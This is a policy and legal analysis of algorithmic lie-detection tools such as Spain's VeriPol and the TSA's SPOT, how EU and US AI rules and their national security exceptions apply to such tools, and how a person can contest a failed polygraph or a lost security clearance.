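At VeriPol's claimed error rates, 96% of the reports it flagged would be false if 57% of all reports were false. If the official figure of 3.98% were right, only 42% of flagged reports would be false, and most of the people under suspicion would be genuine victims. The pilot result lies between 42% and 96%. If every confession was true and everyone who did not confess was honest, about 22% of all reports in the pilot would have had to be false to produce this result.

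Later use did not support the high estimate. In 2019 the police ran 49,702 complaints through VeriPol and concluded, partly by other means, that 2,338 were false, or 4.7%. If 57% had been false, VeriPol alone should have detected about 25,000. The comparison is imperfect because the police counted a complaint as false only once the complainant had admitted it. But a ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20. With a 5% false positive rate, it would flag that many even if every complaint were true.

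### Criticism and withdrawal

Police officers seem to have lost interest in VeriPol before the ministry did. Many told AlgorithmWatch that they had received no proper training, and some found the program inaccurate. In 2022 they used it to analyse 3,762 complaints, 92% fewer than three years earlier. The police judged 511 of these, almost 14%, to be false. This share was higher than before, probably because officers now used VeriPol mainly on stories they already doubted.

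*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, coordinated by Martínez Garay (2025), is the most thorough outside review of VeriPol. Ten academics, most of them lawyers and statisticians at the University of Valencia, carried out the review, which a human rights organisation had commissioned. They criticised the 57% assumption, the small training set and the lack of any protocol for using the tool. They also warned that VeriPol might misjudge people who speak Spanish poorly or use a regional variety, but they could not test this because the police supplied only some information and not the data needed for an audit. They found VeriPol the most opaque of the three official tools they studied, and described many of their own conclusions as conjecture.

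In February 2023 journalists at Civio asked the Interior Ministry for VeriPol's technical specifications, and the ministry refused. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry that October to provide the information. The ministry sent links to press releases about VeriPol's introduction and the prize it had won. In December 2024 Civio asked which police stations used the tool and how often. The ministry replied that the police had stopped using it on 21 October 2024 and again refused to give figures. Civio published the news in March 2025.

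The ministry's stated reason for the withdrawal was that VeriPol "lacks validity in judicial proceedings". This is odd, because the ministry had always described the tool as an aid to investigation, and nobody had needed to present its score in court. The explanation also doesn't address whether VeriPol worked. The Valencia review may have played a part, since Civio dates it to late September 2024, a few weeks before the withdrawal. But the publisher dates the English edition, *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2024), to 23 October, two days after the withdrawal. The EU had also just adopted stricter rules for such tools. By then few officers were using VeriPol, so it was easier to give up than SPOT, which employed thousands of people.

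### Access, power and timing

| Reviewer | Access | Power | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel on SPOT | Briefings, but no list of signs, study data or full report | Advice to the department | One day in February 2011, about four years after the rollout |
| GAO on SPOT | Study data, referral records and interviews with staff | Recommendations to the department and Congress | 2010, 2013 and 2017 |
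| University of Valencia on VeriPol | Published papers and some police information | None | Finished in 2022, published in 2024 |
| Civio on VeriPol | Published paper and press releases | Records requests and complaints to the transparency council | From 2023, five years after the launch |

The expert panel shows that an outside review can be recorded as complete and still check little. In 2010 GAO recommended that independent experts examine the SPOT validation study. The department assembled 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals, but withheld the study's data and the list of signs for security reasons. TSA officials argued that the panel did not need them because it was judging only the method. Several members said the restrictions hampered their work, but GAO recorded the recommendation as implemented. GAO discovered the unequal starting points in the arrest figures only when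 it analysed the data itself, and an expert who had only heard the study described could easily have missed them.

Access alone did not change the TSA's programme, however. In Spain, the transparency council's order did not change VeriPol either, and the ministry answered it with press releases. All these reviews came after the tools were in use, when officials had budgets, staff and reputations to defend. A review before the rollout would only have had to persuade the TSA to wait.

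### Who could examine a classified vetting tool

A machine-learning polygraph would be harder to review than either tool, because DCSA could classify the questions, the features and the cutoff. Journalists and academics would probably get less information than Civio did, but three kinds of official body could get more.

An inspector general audits a department from within and can work with classified files. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in May 2013 that the TSA could not assess SPOT's effectiveness because it had no system of performance measures. The Pentagon's inspector general could ask DCSA for the error rates of DCSA's prototypes. But the Inspector General Act lets the defence secretary stop an audit that touches on intelligence or counterintelligence if he considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress. A tool that screens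 staff for espionage could easily fall under this exception.

GAO is independent of the department and has shown that it can critique a validation study in detail. Federal law gives it a right to agencies' records, although it cannot sue to obtain records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. GAO gave Congress a full report on SPOT and published a version that left out the individual signs but included the number of referrals and arrests. It could report on a polygraph algorithm in the same way, publishing how many truthful people the algorithm fails without revealing which reactions it measures.

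Congressional committees have the strongest powers, since they can compel testimony and Congress controls federal spending. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and can issue subpoenas once the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. According to Biometric Update's *US Democrats prepare to scrutinize federal biometric surveillance*, Bennie Thompson, who may chair the House Homeland Security Committee, has already demanded that the Department of Homeland Security preserve its records. Democrats have questioned the department about facial recognition, immigration databases, social media monitoring and its surveillance contractors.

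*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what lawmakers say they will pursue, and credibility tests are not prominent in these plans. The entries from 24 November to 1 December concern Google, the chip company Nvidia and 12 Homeland Security contractors, and none concerns polygraphs or clearance vetting. The letter to the contractors, from Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats, asks about contracts, data handling and nondisclosure agreements. A committee could put the same questions to the companies building DCSA's prototypes. The armed services and intelligence committees would be the natural ones to do so, since they oversee the agency.

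The new majority will also face limits. The president can veto its bills, and his administration can contest subpoenas by claiming executive privilege, the right to keep some internal communications confidential. Biometric Update adds that an investigation cannot by itself cancel money that Congress has already approved, and some of the immigration and border funds remain available until September 2029. Congress has more control over Polygraph Next, because DCSA's plan depends on new money each year until 2031. Congress could refuse to pay for operational use until GAO had received the scores, labels and cutoffs and had tested the algorithm on people whose truthfulness DCSA's developers did not know. The Department of Homeland Security could disregard GAO's advice on SPOT because the department's funding did not depend on following that advice.

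## AI rules in the United States and Europe, and their national security exceptions

GAO examined SPOT, and the Valencia academics examined VeriPol, years after officials had begun using them. AI rules can make some of that checking happen earlier by requiring tests and records before a tool scores anyone. Whether they do depends more on who uses the tool, and for what purpose, than on the software itself.

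In the EU, a company would probably be breaking the law if it used a program that interviews job applicants through a laptop, films their faces, records their voices and produces a lie score. A border guard could use the same program on travellers if other laws allowed lie detection, and would have to meet detailed conditions from December 2027. The EU's AI law would impose no conditions on a defence ministry that used it to vet its own staff.

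### "Polygraphs or similar tools"

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI mainly by its use. It bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk, which are legal if the developer and the user meet certain duties. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses and includes lie detectors twice. One entry covers AI that police forces use "as polygraphs or similar tools". The other, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers the same tools in migration, asylum and border control. The Act's recitals, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justify the migration entries by the rights at stake, including international protection and good administration.

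Both entries apply only where EU or national law already permits the use, so the list doesn't authorise anyone to use a lie detector. The iBorderCtrl consortium had accepted that its system would need a new law, which the AI Act does not provide.

The Act doesn't define "similar tools". Silent Talker and EyeDetect serve the same purpose as a polygraph, so they would be hard to classify as anything else. VeriPol is less clear because it scored text written by a police officer, but a separate entry covers police tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence. Statewatch's *Cop out* describes another borderline case, a tool that the EU Asylum Agency is developing to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from the way they speak. It would test a person's account of where they come from, but wouldn't label them a liar. It would probably fall under the entry for systems that help examine asylum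 applications.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a listed use is high-risk, so a vendor can't avoid these entries by promising that a human will decide. They also cover private contractors working for an authority, and treat several linked programs as one system if their joint output influences a decision. A company therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a lie detector into a pulse camera, a voice analyser and a dashboard.

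An exemption covers minor tasks such as preparatory work, but the law firm William Fry points out that it never applies to profiling. A lie score closely fits the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as a person's reliability or behaviour.

One weakness is that classification depends on the purpose the developer declares, so a company could sell its program as a stress monitor and leave border guards to draw their own conclusions. But Annex III also lists emotion recognition, and according to Hogan Lovells, the draft guidelines cover systems that use facial expressions, gestures or raised voices as proxies for emotion. The relabelled product would therefore probably still be high-risk.

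### What the duties would require of a lie detector

The developer of a high-risk system must test it against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The training data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. Meeting this second duty is especially hard with a lie detector, because developers often can't tell which labels are wrong. The developer must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions and design the system to record events automatically.

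An authority that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it, with the power to disregard its output. The Act explicitly requires that these people be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the experiments on human review suggest that awareness is not enough if the reviewer has no other evidence. The authority must keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell people that it is using the system on them, although police may withhold this in some circumstances.

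A public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how humans will supervise the system and where people can complain. The body must then register its use of the system in an EU database, where police and migration tools go into a section that the public can't see. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, unless another law provides an exception.

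iBorderCtrl's lie detector would have had trouble with several of these duties. Its developers had not fixed the cutoffs in advance, and they would have had to state its modest accuracy in the instructions for guards. Since even the developers reportedly could not explain its scores, an official could have told a traveller only that the score counted against her.

The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and the developers of police and border lie detectors check their own compliance before selling them. A tool that wrongly flags a quarter of honest travellers might therefore reach the market with complete documentation. The first outside examiner would usually be a national data protection authority, whose staff know more about privacy law than psychophysiology. The Act's requirements would produce the records an auditor needs, but someone would still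 have to conduct the audit and decide what rate of false alarms is acceptable.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices apply this to recruitment too. Under the guidelines, "safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the safety exception to catch thieves. The guidelines exclude programs that analyse only written text from the ban, because it concerns inferences from biometric data such as a face or voice.

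A program that scores applicants' nervousness from their faces is clearly within the ban. A lie score is harder to classify. The ban refers to "emotions", whereas the Act's definition of emotion recognition refers to "emotions or intentions", so a vendor could argue that an intention to deceive isn't an emotion. This argument is weak for a tool that detects lies through fear or stress, since it has to infer the emotion first. It would be stronger for EyeDetect, which is supposed to measure mental effort.

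The recitals justify the ban partly by the imbalance of power between employer and employee and partly by doubts about the science, including limited reliability and poor generalisation across groups and situations. Those doubts are just as strong at a border, and a traveller there has even less power than a job applicant, yet lawmakers allowed the same inference at borders under conditions. A police force could therefore be forbidden to score emotions in job interviews but allowed to use the same program on suspects.

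### Later dates, and an exclusion by purpose

The ban on workplace emotion inference has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*. The Omnibus left existing bans in place, according to the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

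At the end of 2026, a border agency that tried a lie detector would not yet have to meet the AI Act's duties on testing, logging or explanation. Data protection law would still apply, including its limits on fully automated decisions. The AI Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so an agency has some reason to buy early.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act also excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. A private contractor that vets staff for an intelligence service is therefore excluded, as is the service itself. Because the exclusion depends only on purpose, software can gain or lose it when its use changes, even if the code stays the same.

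| Use of the lie score | Status under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Company or police force scores applicants' faces and voices | Banned if it infers emotions | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Company scores applicants' written answers | High-risk, as a recruitment tool | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Police score a suspect or witness | High-risk | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Border guards score a traveller | High-risk | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
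| Defence ministry vets staff who handle secrets | Outside the Act | No duties |

The recitals of the EU AI Act address products that have both exempt and regulated uses. If an army lends its lie detector to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to the police use. If a company sells the same product to border guards and an intelligence service, the company must meet the Act's requirements for the product, but the intelligence service need not follow the rules for users. The service could therefore benefit from tests required for the civilian market. If it commissioned its own version, the Act would not require any testing.

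The national security exception is hardest to apply where security and ordinary administration overlap. If a state scored every passenger at an airport and called the programme national security, EU judges would probably be sceptical, because the Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The court linked the term to the essential functions of the state and the prevention of serious threats to them, such as terrorism. Routine checks for false visas wouldn't qualify. Vetting of airport staff could be argued either way, and a person who failed might have to go to court to find out which rules applied.

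### The American rules for civilian agencies

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for federal agencies. The agencies' main AI rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises them for the president. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, concerns "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on matters such as a person's civil liberties, privacy or access to employment.

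Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also offer affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to adopt these practices. A senior AI official may waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and small pilot projects can be exempt from some of the rules.

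If US Customs and Border Protection used the imaginary interview program to reject applicants or turn back travellers, it would normally have to follow the memorandum. But an agency could argue that the score was one factor among many, not the "principal basis" for the decision. The EU's approach leaves less room for this argument, because the presence of a human makes no difference. The argument would be weakest where a failed test ends an application and strongest in clearance cases, because defence rules generally bar adjudicators from acting on an unresolved polygraph test alone. An agency could thus use a rule meant to protect applicants to argue that the algorithm doesn't need testing.

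M-25-21 also excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal law defines this as an information system that involves, for example, intelligence activities, military command or weapons, or that is protected as classified. The definition also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, but systems for routine administration, such as payroll and personnel management, don't qualify on that basis.

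Clearance vetting is partly personnel management, so DCSA could not use the mission heading to exempt an ordinary hiring tool. It would have a stronger case for Polygraph Next, because the narrower defence screening test covers espionage and foreign contacts, which connects it with counterintelligence. The agency could also classify the system. If either approach succeeded, the civilian safeguards would not apply to the people whose careers depend most on the test.

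### A national security framework and its replacement

Another set of rules covered this gap for about 20 months. In October 2024, President Joe Biden signed NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) required agencies to assess risks before using high-impact AI and included a category for AI that affects federal personnel.

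The framework also restricted emotion inference. According to DataGuidance, agencies could not use AI to "detect, measure, or infer an individual's emotional state" from data about that person without "a lawful and justified reason", such as supporting the health of consenting government staff. Catching spies is lawful and an agency would certainly call it justified, so the restriction might not have stopped an AI polygraph, though someone would have had to justify its use. The rule applied in May 2025, the date of a DCSA flowchart in which language models estimate a clearance applicant's emotions.

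Two other parts of the framework fit lie scores better. The first treated AI as high-impact if it classified someone as an insider threat and so influenced decisions about that person's job or liberty. The second covered AI that significantly shaped decisions on hiring, promotion or dismissal. Agencies using such AI were to consult the workforce, tell people when AI had contributed to an adverse decision about them and, where practicable, offer human reconsideration. A DCSA examinee who failed an algorithmic test could have argued that both parts applied, but the framework created no right to sue.

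The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Donald Trump on 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, although NSPM-11 doesn't name it. NSPM-11 requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for testing and validation. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. It contains no restriction on inferring emotions and no specific safeguards for staff. It mentions personnel vetting only once, as help that the government may offer AI companies.

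The memorandum defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". If an agency's requirements for a lie detector do not include an error rate, a program that gives the same chart the same score every time could be called reliable even if it fails many honest people.

The memorandum gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a more specific AI policy for those systems. The policy should resemble M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", so it could restore much of what the framework provided, but there is no public sign that the government has issued it. The committee usually works on cybersecurity, the subject of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, and expertise in that field doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a computer can recognise a liar. Intelligence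 and defence officials were also due to submit standard testing methods for review by 3 October.

Observers disagree about the direction of the change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that policy has shifted decisively from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, objects that agencies receive little guidance on how to protect rights. By contrast, Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the June directives as more cautious than the administration's earlier policy. Klare discusses advanced AI models in general, and the administration may well have become more careful about those. For people taking a security test, however, the change removed written protections and has not yet visibly replaced them.

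### What binds the Pentagon now

A 2021 Defense Department memo also sets out six tenets of "responsible AI", which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. In October 2026 GAO published a review of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most of the project teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

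Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are a memo and "not a department instruction". The office that promotes them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The ten projects were weapons and military tools, some at an early stage, so the results can't show how DCSA treats its polygraph prototypes. But they are a reason not to assume that laboratories test for the principles in the memo.

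The department has stricter rules for using AI to write software. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A human must approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical for security or safety. If programmers used a chatbot to write part of a polygraph program, the instruction would protect the department against faulty code, but it would not require anyone to check whether the finished program detects lies.

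In October the department also issued contract templates to ensure that the language models it buys are truthful and politically neutral, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which cites DefenseScoop. The templates could matter for an avatar interviewer, but they cover what the model says, not how it judges the applicant's statements.

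| Rule | Relevance to a lie score | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Testing, oversight and appeals in civilian agencies | In force, but excludes national security systems |
| National security framework of October 2024 | Emotion inference, insider-threat labels, decisions about staff | Almost certainly rescinded in June 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | General duties to test AI and remain accountable | In force |
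| New AI policy for national security systems | Could resemble M-25-21 | Due 3 September 2026, not visibly issued |
| Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | Verification and monitoring | Guidance without the force of an instruction |
| Defence and intelligence polygraph directives | Examiners, questions and review | In force, but written for human scoring |

The last row describes the most concrete protection a clearance applicant has. But the directives have no rules on training data, cutoffs a program learned, or updates that change the score. DCSA could add such rules without waiting for the White House.

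### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires states to manage AI's risks to human rights, keep adequate records and provide effective remedies. It might have set a minimum standard for the United States and the EU, which both signed at the outset, but a signature alone does not oblige a government to apply a treaty.

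The convention treats national security and national defence differently. A state is "not required" to apply it to activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. Matters of national defence are excluded without that condition. A civilian intelligence service that used a lie detector would still have to meet this general condition, while an army could claim that the convention does not apply to its vetting.

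The difference is smaller in practice, because the condition refers to obligations that states already have and specifies no test, record or regulator. European governments remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights even when they act for national security, so a person harmed by a lie score could rely on that older treaty. It protects privacy in general terms, so a court would have to work out what a fair algorithmic test requires.

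### Whether the exceptions are justified

The EU defends the AI Act's national security exclusion mainly by arguing that it lacks legal authority in this area. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the EU adds in the Act's recitals that military activity has its own body of international law. This is a strong legal argument for why Brussels can't write the rules for a French or Polish intelligence service, but it doesn't justify France or Poland leaving those services without rules. Each could pass a national law that applies the Act's duties to security vetting, and appoint its own inspectors.

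The American government stresses speed. NSPM-11 criticizes "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", and a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises advanced systems for soldiers and intelligence officers. A commander who needs to identify an incoming drone can't wait for an impact assessment, but this argument fits clearance vetting poorly. DCSA's plan for Polygraph Next runs until 2031, so a trial of several months would delay it little. The case for urgency was stronger for PCASS, but its years of use in Afghanistan left plenty of time for a proper evaluation.

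Secrecy is the most serious reason. If a foreign service learned which reactions an algorithm weighs most heavily, it could train its agents to control them. A list of the people who failed could show an adversary whom to recruit. These are good reasons to protect the features, the exact questions and the personal results, but not every fact about the system. The government admits that it often protects the wrong things. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An earlier Air Force notice mentioned frequent overclassification.

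Critics can also point to how the AI Act treats the police, who also need to keep some information secret. The Act puts police systems in the non-public part of the database. When a police or migration authority develops a system itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read them. This arrangement combines confidentiality with outside inspection, and it would also be possible for a defence ministry.

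Complying with several duties would reveal little or nothing to an enemy. An agency can keep logs without publishing them. It can register a system on a classified list, which would at least let an inspector know that the system exists. It can train reviewers and give them authority to overrule the score without telling anyone how the algorithm works. It can also write secret and public versions of an impact assessment, as GAO did with its report on SPOT.

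Testing is the most valuable duty, and its main result is safe to publish. Suppose DCSA claimed that its algorithm wrongly fails fewer than 1% of truthful people. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors among 299 truthful volunteers would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. A trial of that size with no errors would therefore support the claim, at least under the conditions of the trial. Publishing the result would not reveal to a spy which signals to suppress. The rate at which liars pass is more sensitive, because a high figure would weaken the deterrent. The agency could reasonably give it only to cleared reviewers and congressional committees.

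The duty to explain is the hardest to reconcile with secrecy. A detailed explanation of a high score could teach people how to beat the test, and even knowing how far the score was from the cutoff would help someone who planned to try again. But DCSA could tell a person that software had scored the test, which topic had produced the result and whether a human had reached the same conclusion before seeing the score.

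## How a person can contest a failed test or a lost clearance

Suppose an intelligence analyst, Nora Lind, takes a polygraph test, and the scoring software reports a 96% probability of deception, just above the 95% cutoff. She reacted most strongly to the question about unreported foreign contacts, but she insists that she told the truth. Her options for contesting the result depend on what else she said during the test and on whether she is a military officer, a civilian employee, a contractor or an outside applicant.

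### The rule against relying on the test alone

Lind's best protection is a sentence in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), or Security Executive Agent Directive 4, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets clearance policy for the whole government. It bars agencies from taking adverse action under the guidelines "solely on the basis of polygraph examination technical calls" without other significant information. A technical call is a judgment on the charts, such as "significant response". According to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017), no earlier edition of the guidelines had mentioned the polygraph. The Department of Defense (1984) already had a similar rule for its own staff.

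The sentence names the polygraph, which could matter for Polygraph Next. If DCSA used cameras to score people and gave the system another name, an agency could argue that the system's verdicts were not "polygraph examination technical calls". ODNI could prevent this by extending the rule to every kind of credibility assessment.

Under the Department of Defense procedures, officials must tell Lind that her test is unresolved. If the agency that requested the test thinks the result raises a significant question about her clearance, it must offer her another test. If she fails again, the head of her component (the army, for example, or a defence agency) may open a counterintelligence investigation.

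The component head may also temporarily suspend Lind's access or refuse her an assignment that depends on it. Either step requires a written finding that the information is so sensitive that her access would be an unacceptable risk. Lind then has 30 days to appeal to the component head, whose decision is final, so the same official may make the finding and decide the appeal. The suspension must not contribute to a dismissal or any other adverse personnel action.

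Another exception applies to people who refuse the test. If Lind's job requires a polygraph and she won't take one, the department may deny her access or the job. In *Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job*, an article on a recruitment company's blog, Jones points out that the 2017 rule doesn't stop an agency from withholding access it made conditional on the test.

Defence agencies seem to have followed the rule in their formal decisions. For a Department of Defense compliance study (2011), contractors reviewed a random sample of files and interviewed officials, covering a year with 41,057 screening tests. They found no adverse action against anyone who had failed or refused a test without also making an admission. They knew of one earlier case of such action, in which the Secretary of Defense had granted the employee's appeal. Jones reports a similar result for fiscal 2002, when 267 of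 8,512 screening tests produced a significant response, substantive information or both. None of the people who took those 267 tests had lost access when the department reported, although 20 cases were still open.

About 94% of the screening tests in the 2011 study ended with "no significant response". The other 6%, roughly 2,500 tests, includes those in which people confessed to something, so few truthful people can have ended the process with a failed result. This is much better for loyal staff than the National Research Council's example, in which 16% of them fail. But the Council's figures also suggest that a test that fails so few people probably lets most spies through.

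The study is limited evidence of fair treatment because the Pentagon commissioned it and the reviewers looked mainly at formal actions. The reviewers also found that the department's course for adjudicators did not teach the rule.

### How the score can hurt her anyway

A failed test leads to more questions. Suppose the examiner returns to foreign contacts, and Lind remembers and mentions two dinners with a Danish engineer she met at a conference and never reported. The rule no longer protects her, because the agency now has information other than the charts. It can cite the dinners in its written reasons and leave out the score. Lind can explain the dinners but gets no opportunity to show that the score was wrong, even though she mentioned them only because the score led to more questions.

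Admissions are common. In the 2011 study, the National Security Agency (NSA), which asks about crime and drugs as well as espionage, obtained them in 20.7% of tests over five months, compared with about 12% in other defence programmes. Most of the NSA's admissions concerned general suitability, and only 85 of the 1,555 concerned counterintelligence. An admission unrelated to spying can still threaten a clearance. In *Bierly v. Department of Defense*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a probationary Air Force employee had admitted in a polygraph interview to viewing certain types of pornography. DCSA told him and his employer that he would probably lose his clearance. The Air Force suspended his access and announced that it would dismiss him, and he resigned.

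A polygraph score can also become grounds for accusing a person of misconduct. Under ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), failure to cooperate with a test, including "confirmed polygraph countermeasures", may lead to an adverse decision. A person may breathe slowly to trick the test or to stay calm. If a program labelled slow breathing a countermeasure and an official treated the label as confirmation, a reading of the charts would become evidence of misconduct, and the rule against relying on technical calls might not cover it. ODNI doesn't define "confirmed", so an agency could adopt software to detect countermeasures without deciding how much proof is needed to confirm one.

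Delay affects employees and applicants differently. The 2011 study found that intelligence agencies usually let employees with unresolved tests keep their access under a conditional clearance, while months passed between examinations. These employees still have a salary, but an applicant may have to take another job while she waits. If she does, the agency never has to decide her case.

Employees who fail a polygraph test can also be reassigned. John Morter, who worked for a defence intelligence unit, was moved to another post after failing several tests. He sued for disability discrimination, and the D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld judgment for the department in an unpublished ruling.

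### Notice, reply, hearing and appeal

If the agency decides to deny or revoke Lind's clearance, she can contest the decision under Executive Order 12968 (Federal Register, 1995). The agency must give her written reasons for the decision, as detailed as national security permits. She may hire a lawyer at her own expense, ask for the documents it was based on, reply in writing and appear in person at some stage. She may then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

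An agency head can withhold any of these steps by certifying that the step would reveal classified information and damage national security, and the certification is conclusive. By its terms, the order creates no rights, so Lind can't sue to enforce it. These procedures also don't begin while an agency is only retesting her or waiting.

| If Lind is | First reply | Hearing | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
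| A military officer | In writing and by video to DCSA | Optional, before a judge who makes a recommendation | Her service's appeals board |
| A civilian defence employee | In writing and by video to DCSA | Optional, before a judge who makes a recommendation | Her component's appeals board |
| A contractor who needs ordinary secret or top secret access | In writing | Before a judge who decides the case | An appeal board of three judges |
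| An outside applicant whose clearance the agency denies | In writing | A personal appearance at some stage | A panel or the agency head |
| An outside applicant whose job offer the agency withdraws for another reason | None under the order | None under the order | The agency |

DCSA's *Appeal an Investigation Decision* describes the video appearance as a chance to add information before the agency makes its final determination. The appearance is fairly new, part of procedures that apply to cases from 9 December 2024. DCSA's *Security Review Proceedings FAQ* says these procedures cover service members, civilian employees and contractors who need sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence with extra restrictions on access.

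If DCSA still rules against her, Lind can ask for a personal appearance before a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). DCSA's early guidance left this unclear, and ClearanceJobs' *New DCSA Due Process and Appeals Procedure* (2025) reports that the flow chart on the agency's website omitted the option. DCSA later corrected the website. According to ClearanceJobs, anyone whose clearance the agency denies or revokes under this procedure may see a judge, even if they never answered the original reasons.

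That judge only makes a recommendation, according to DOHA's *Personal Appearance Program*. If Lind is an army officer, the final decision belongs to the board that the U.S. Army's *Personnel Security Appeals Board (PSAB)* describes, which has a chairman and two members who change every month. She has 30 days to submit a written appeal directly to the board. An officer may have more to lose than a civilian because the military treats all its posts as national security positions, even those that involve no secrets, according to the Department of War's *Financial Readiness Security Clearance Tool Kit*. (The Defense Department now also calls itself the Department of War.)

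As a contractor with ordinary access, Lind would get a stronger hearing. The DOHA judge decides the case, and Lind may cross-examine witnesses, according to DCSA. But she must have her evidence ready before the judge decides. The Appeal Board doesn't rehear the case, according to ClearanceJobs' *Majority of DOHA Appeals Still Result in Clearance Denial* (2021). She has 15 days from the judge's decision to file notice of appeal and 45 days to submit her arguments. *DOHA Hearings*, a recruitment company's guide, adds that the board accepts no new evidence. If an expert found a fault in the scoring program a week after the judge's decision, Lind could not use the finding in her appeal.

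The process can also be slow. In the case behind DOHA's *Appeal Board Decision* (2025), which concerned an applicant's conduct and use of computers, the department issued its reasons in May 2023 and the board ruled nearly 27 months later, in August 2025. The applicant had no lawyer.

An outside applicant is in the weakest position. The order requires no review if an agency withdraws a conditional job offer for a reason other than denial of a clearance. An agency that has denied a clearance may not use a finding of unsuitability to avoid the review. But if Lind received a letter stating only that the agency had chosen other candidates, she would have little chance of proving that her score was the reason.

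### Getting the charts and the software's output

An agency must give Lind the documents on which it based a denial within 30 days of her request, but only those she could obtain under the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act. She may also request the whole investigative file, as far as national security and other laws allow.

The file may contain only the short Report of Examination, without a numerical score. The charts stay in the technical report at the office that gave the test, and the Department of Defense procedures don't give the person tested a right to see that report.

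A person who failed a test could request the records behind her result under the Privacy Act, which gives people access to records that agencies file under their names. The Act allows exemptions for classified material and for some test material whose release would compromise the fairness of the test. The charts and a saved score are records about her, so she would have a reasonable argument for seeing them. A cutoff that applies to everyone and a list of software versions are not about her, so she would have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act unless the agency also noted them in her file. The agency might reply that releasing them would help people beat the test.

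A hearing doesn't give an applicant access to the polygraph office's technical report. Under Defense Department Directive 5220.6, which covers contractor cases, an applicant can obtain only unprivileged material controlled by the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, and the polygraph office keeps the report. The applicant can question an examiner who testifies. But if the government's case is about the applicant's conduct, such as two dinners with a Danish engineer, the government doesn't have to call the examiner or mention the scoring program.

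### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

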